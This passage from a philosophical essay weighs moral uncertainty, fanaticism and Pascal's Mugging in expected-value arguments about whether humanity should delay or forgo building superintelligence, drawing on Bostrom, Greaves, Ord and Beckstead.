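Letting the stakes count without limit leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory that a person thinks is almost certainly false determines what she should do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but has 0.0001% credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the expected-value rule, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. If she had a similar credence in Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence, and gave it the same weight as the ban on lying, the rule would forbid launching superintelligence, because Jonas's ban would easily outweigh the total view's 10⁵² lives.

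Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, which Greaves and Ord adapt, involves only one theory of value. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. He is almost certainly lying, but if you name a large enough reward, the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive. Most people would keep the wallet, which suggests ignoring sufficiently small probabilities.

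A rule that ignores chances below one in a million would still count a 1% credence in the total view. Greaves and Ord compare acting on such a credence to insuring a house, which is sensible even though the owner will probably never make a claim. They think an honest inquirer should give the total and critical-level views at least about 1% credence, but they also think it reasonable to treat the total view's dominance as a reason to reject the expected-value rule.

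But the 1% has to be multiplied by other probabilities. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that Bostrom's 10⁵² lives are achievable, and a 0.5% chance that forgoing superintelligence would prevent them. The three chances multiply to one in two million, which is below the cut-off. The total view could still decide the choice if the future at stake is less ambitious. Suppose biological humans settling the reachable universe is 10% likely to be achievable, and the other chances stay the same. The combined chance is then one in 200,000, and 10³² lives at those odds still far outweigh 10¹⁰.

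A cut-off also has a drawback. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's finding that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or inconsistent in how it ranks options across choices. A reckless approach means giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. A timid approach sometimes rules out accepting even a minute reduction in the chance of success, however much larger the prize. People who reject fanaticism must therefore accept timidity or inconsistency.

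### Keeping the choice open

Bostrom's case for preserving humanity's options starts from the same uncertainty about value. In his 2013 paper, he imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked best to them but was badly flawed. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a wish of this kind, and so would launching a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

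Bostrom wants humanity to gain better judgement, coordination and technology without corrupting its values, and he does not assume that the shortest route is best. This supports a delay if people use it to prepare, since waiting alone would not bring many of the gains he hopes for.

The benefit of leaving the choice open depends on who will make it later. Suppose someone is 70% sure that humanity should forgo superintelligence and 30% sure that it should build it, and considers the two possible mistakes equally bad. A permanent ban then has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose that if humanity waits and building is right, there is a 50% chance that people will discover this and build. If they never build by mistake, waiting has an 85% chance of leading to the right choice. But if there is a 10% chance that they build anyway if forgoing is right, waiting has only a 78% chance. If the chance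 of that mistake is 25%, the figure is 67.5%, and a permanent ban is better, provided it lasts. People who fear astronomical suffering may therefore want to give up the option even if they are unsure of their own values.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. If superintelligence could cure ageing, the people who died during a ten-year delay, over 600 million at today's rate, could never benefit from a later decision to build. If each lost 1,400 years of life, the total loss would equal about 10¹⁰ century-long lives. With 1% credence in the total view and the original expected-value rule, the delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of the good future by one part in 10⁴⁰. In this calculation, the possible future outweighs the people who would die waiting for a launch, just as it outweighs the people a launch would endanger. Anyone who rejects the calculation as fanatical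 when it favours launching therefore can't rely on it to justify delay.

Without that arithmetic, the case for a long delay depends much more on how the delay affects the living. The 99 delegates accepted a 150-year delay because they expected a launch to be bad for the people they represent. If they accepted the worked case in Bostrom's 2026 model, they would want to launch after 7.3 years. The delegate for the total view would ask for centuries more, and the other 99 could no longer agree without making the living worse off.
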